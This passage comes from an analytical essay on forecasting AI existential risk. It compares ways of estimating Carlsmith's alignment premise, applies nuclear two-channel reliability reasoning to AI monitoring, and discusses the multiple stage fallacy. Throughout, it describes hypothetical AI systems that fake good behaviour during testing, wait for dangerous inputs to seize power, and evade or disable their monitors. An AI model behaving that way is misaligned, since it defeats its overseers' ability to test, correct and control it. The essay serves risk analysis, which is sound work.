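Another forecaster has the same beliefs but uses a single yes-or-no label. Since only 20% of the systems are aligned, this forecaster calls 80% misaligned, then borrows Carlsmith's probabilities of 65% for high-impact failures and 40% for disempowerment. The result is 80% × 65% × 40% = 20.8%. With Carlsmith's figures for timelines, incentives and catastrophe, the two estimates become

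four categories: 65% × 80% × 7.8% × 95% ≈ 3.9%

one label: 65% × 80% × 20.8% × 95% ≈ 10.3%

The forecasters agree about every kind of system, yet one estimate is more than two and a half times the other. The borrowed figures imply that a misaligned system has a 26% chance of leading to disempowerment. In this example the average is only 9.75%, because three quarters of the misaligned systems misbehave only where little is at stake. If the forecaster with one label used 9.75% instead, both estimates would be 7.8%. So a yes-or-no label gives the same estimate as the categories if the forecaster recalculates the later probabilities. The main benefit of the categories is that they make this step hard to forget.

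A premise limited to high-stakes inputs does nearly as well. If pervasive misalignment extends to those inputs, the first two rows count as misaligned. They cover 20% of systems and have an average 37.5% chance of disempowerment. This gives 7.5%, or about 3.7% after applying the other premises. The estimate leaves out only the 0.3 points from the third row.

The category estimate is sensitive to how systems are classified. Moving five percentage points of systems from the third row to the second raises the total from 7.8% to 9.3%. Testers could easily misclassify that many, given how often models in experiments have shown their worst behaviour only in response to an unexpected cue. The estimate is also sensitive to the 0.5% figure. If it were 5%, the third row would contribute as much to the total as pervasive misalignment does.

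Neither result corrects Carlsmith's 5%, because the example replaces his comparison of difficulties with a share of systems. Most systems could be misaligned even if alignment were easy, for instance because careless companies skipped a simple fix. If alignment were hard, regulators could still keep nearly all the misaligned systems off the market.

A share also doesn't specify how many systems there are. If ten companies each built one system, and the results were independent, a 5% share of pervasive misalignment would mean a 40% chance that at least one system was pervasively misaligned. The 7.8% therefore applies only if the outcome depends on a single system, or on many that all turn out alike.

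### Reasons to keep a yes-or-no premise

A system that would seize power if it got the chance is dangerous no matter how rarely the chance comes. Similarly, a bank clerk who would empty the vault if someone left it open might get that chance once in a career of 10,000 working days. The clerk's rate of theft would be one in 10,000 days, or zero if the vault was never left open. Neither figure would help the bank much in deciding whether to give the clerk a key.

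Carlsmith similarly considers it at least "a red flag about your project" if people are building AI systems that would harm them or seize power over them in some physically possible circumstances. He also cites a rule from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that developers should build systems that never look for ways to kill them, instead of counting on the search to fail. A system whose searches had failed a million times would have a perfect safety record, but a later search could succeed if circumstances changed.

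The remark works better as a warning to developers than as a premise in a forecast. It covers every physically possible circumstance, and almost every system would probably count as misaligned under a premise that broad.

A guessed misbehaviour rate can also seem more precise than it is, because a figure such as one in 100,000 looks like a measurement. If the estimates of exposure, rate and stakes could each be ten times too low, their product could be 1,000 times too low. A 20% estimate for a yes-or-no premise can be at most five times too low, because no probability exceeds 100%. This comparison somewhat understates the uncertainty in the yes-or-no approach, since anyone who estimates the later steps still needs a view about frequency and stakes, even if they never write it down.

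Carlsmith says his premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market, and he encourages others to define them better. But he warns that overly precise versions can artificially narrow the range of scenarios that count.

### Safe and dangerous inputs

Carlsmith's later essays keep a strict standard for some inputs and relax it for others. *Giving AIs safe motivations* contrasts dangerous inputs with safe ones, on which an AI has no real chance of going rogue successfully. Developers can test an AI on safe inputs, find its mistakes and try again, but if it makes a mistake on a dangerous input, they could lose control permanently. Carlsmith calls the resulting problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers have to use evidence from inputs they can safely test to secure good behaviour on inputs they can't.

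He divides the task into four steps. Developers first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs. They then make sure it is not faking this good behaviour to mislead them. Next, they rule out other reasons why it might stop following instructions on dangerous inputs, such as a temptation it has never met. Finally, they give it instructions that exclude going rogue.

Carlsmith allows some room for error in the first step. An AI that sometimes lies or cheats on safe inputs will not necessarily try to take over the world when it can, although he says researchers don't yet know which flaws lead to which kinds of dangerous behaviour. He allows much less in the second step, because if an AI is deliberately hiding what it would do on dangerous inputs, developers are already in serious trouble by the time it receives one.

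Carlsmith doesn't think good behaviour on untested inputs is always hard to secure. For example, he is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, even if the friend has never had one. He also imagines an AI that developers have trained not to press a button for extra computing power, even though pressing it would help the AI do its tasks. If the AI left the button alone the first time it met fans of several other American football teams, it would very probably do the same the first time it met Miami Dolphins fans. He accepts that the move to dangerous inputs may be a bigger change, because a safe test cannot reproduce everything about a real chance to gain power.

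One success is not enough, because each move to a new set of dangerous inputs has to work the first time, and fewer inputs are safe as AI systems become more capable. Carlsmith suggests that a superintelligence with enough skill at manipulation might be dangerous for people to talk to at any length. A forecaster who limits the alignment premise to high-stakes inputs would therefore have to redraw the boundary for each generation of systems. For example, customer chats might be low-stakes for today's models but high-stakes for their successors.

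Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI can meet this standard without fully sharing human values. If developers built a system to pursue long-term goals as hard as it could, even a small flaw in those goals might be disastrous. He prefers building systems that follow instructions safely, because he thinks this leaves more room for error. The most important motivations would then be those that make the AI reject rogue options, much as an honest person rejects theft without calculating whether they would gain from it.

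A forecaster can ask a yes-or-no question about the dangerous inputs a system will meet and use rates for everything else. This separates how many chances to go rogue a system gets from whether it would take them. Carlsmith's original premise combines the two.

### Combining a chance of perfection with a failure rate

Safety engineers have a formula that combines a yes-or-no property with a rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. One example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so its target was at most one failure in every 1,000 demands. The backup is much simpler, hard-wired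 equipment that might have no design faults.

Call the main system A and the backup B. Let p(A) be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and p(B) the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reactor can fail to shut down only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. Leaving hardware breakdowns aside, this gives

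P(both fail on one demand) ≤ p(A) × p(B)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability is at most one in 100,000.

Engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels, because both tend to fail on the same difficult demands. Using the probability that B is perfect avoids this problem, because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Once the two probabilities are known, learning that B has a flaw somewhere is no evidence about whether A will fail on a given demand. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for doubts about both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements they share. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value, which would double the total here.

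A failure rate and a claim of perfection require different evidence. Random testing under realistic conditions can support a failure rate as low as about one in 10,000. A claim of perfection requires a simple design and thorough analysis, perhaps including a mathematical proof, and a single failure in testing refutes it.

In an estimate of AI risk, p(B) could be the chance that a model would ever try to seize power, and p(A) the chance that monitors fail to stop an attempt. If these were 10% and 1%, the risk at each opportunity to seize power would be at most 0.1%. But a misaligned model might evade or disable its monitors, whereas a flaw in Sizewell's backup does not make the main system fail. So the forecaster would have to use the monitors' failure rate against a model trying to get past them, which could be far above 1%. Perfection is also harder to believe in a large neural network than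 in Sizewell's backup, which is much simpler.

The idea of perfection is still useful because it sets a limit on the chance of failure that does not depend on how often a component is used. If a component has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1%. With a known failure rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure starts much lower, but it reaches 1% after ten million uses and keeps rising.

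Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later weakened the claim in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, replacing "possibly perfect" with "quasi-perfect". A quasi-perfect channel can have a failure rate above zero, as long as it is very unlikely to fail in its whole working life.

### A rate can express a yes-or-no belief

The usual reply to the case for a yes-or-no premise is that a rate can express the same belief, because it can be zero, close to one or uncertain. Let p be the probability that a system tries to seize power on any one dangerous input. The table gives the chance of at least one attempt for three forecasters who all put the average value of p at 10%.

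| Belief about p | 1 dangerous input | 10 dangerous inputs | 100 dangerous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of zero, 10% chance of one | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% chance of zero, 20% chance of one half | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Certain to be 10% | 10% | 65% | Above 99.9% |

The first row is the yes-or-no view, in which the system either takes every chance to seek power or takes none. The number of chances then makes no difference, as long as there is at least one. A forecaster can also express this view as a belief that the rate at which the system takes these chances is either 0 or 1. The middle row describes a system that takes some chances but not others.

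This answers the objection about rare opportunities. The bank clerk steals every day the vault is open and never on other days, so the clerk looks safe only if the rate of theft is averaged over the whole career. Estimates should therefore keep dangerous inputs in a separate context.

Estimating how often a model misbehaves, rather than whether it does, does not answer the worry about false precision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a model never misbehaves and a 50% chance that it misbehaves on one input in 1,000. After 5,000 clean tests, the chance that it misbehaves falls to about 0.7%. But if the bad possibility is instead a model that behaves perfectly in every test and seizes power on dangerous inputs, the same tests leave its probability at 50%. More detail about rates would not help this forecaster, who might as well report a single probability that the model would refuse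 to seize power, which is a yes-or-no premise again.

### Whether extra premises make an estimate too low

Forecasters who split up the alignment premise also have to consider the multiple stage fallacy. Soares says in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this bias pushes the product of n probabilities towards 1 in 2^n when people try to look reasonably uncertain about each step. That is 1 in 64 for six premises and 1 in 8 for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

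He thinks the later probabilities should often be extreme, because whatever makes the first steps come true probably makes the others likely too. His own quick estimates come to about 69% with six premises and 77% with three, and he suspects that he hasn't fully corrected for the problem either. As a check, he suggests also breaking down the chance of survival. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that he found the framing helpful, but that humanity could survive even if not all three held.

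Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, worried that people estimating the chance of a catastrophe tend to picture one dangerous system. In his view, lasting safety would require that nobody deploys such a system. If that is hard to achieve, very high probabilities for some premises may be justified even though they feel overconfident.

Carlsmith answers that some predictions do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it makes sense to split the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. The skill is working out how many separate parts an argument has. Where one factor would make several premises true together, he would make that factor a premise. He considers three premises close to the minimum for AI takeover, because people can be unsure for different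 reasons about whether the technology will arrive, whether alignment is hard and whether humanity will fail to cope. However, he was sympathetic to Soares's point that AI systems able to cause a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to disempower everyone, and was considering linking the premises about damage and disempowerment more closely.

The 1 in 2^n pattern is at most a tendency. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises gave them probabilities from 5% to 90%, with no cluster around 50%. They could still have underestimated how closely the premises are linked.

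Categories and contexts are less exposed to this bias because forecasters add them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* draws a similar contrast between Carlsmith's six conditions, which must all hold, and a later argument by Soares in which any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. But adding can make the total too high. If someone lists 20 contexts and is reluctant to put the risk in any of them below 1%, the sum comes to at least 20% before they have considered any evidence. The estimate of the stakes within each context may still be a product of several steps, so Soares's criticism applies there. Forecasters can check for either bias by merging some of the steps or categories, estimating again and seeing whether the total changes.

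### Questions for judging a published estimate

- Is one triggering input enough to make a system misaligned, or does the definition set a minimum frequency or minimum stakes?
- Did the forecaster estimate the later premises for the same systems that the alignment premise counts?
- Does the estimate cover one system or many, and over what period and how much use?
- Which rates come from real use, which from tests and which from judgement?
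- How many dangerous inputs does the forecaster expect systems to meet, and what is the evidence that they would behave well on them?
- Does the calculation allow for systems that wait for an opportunity and for copies that fail together?
- Would the total change much if the forecaster merged two premises or split a category?
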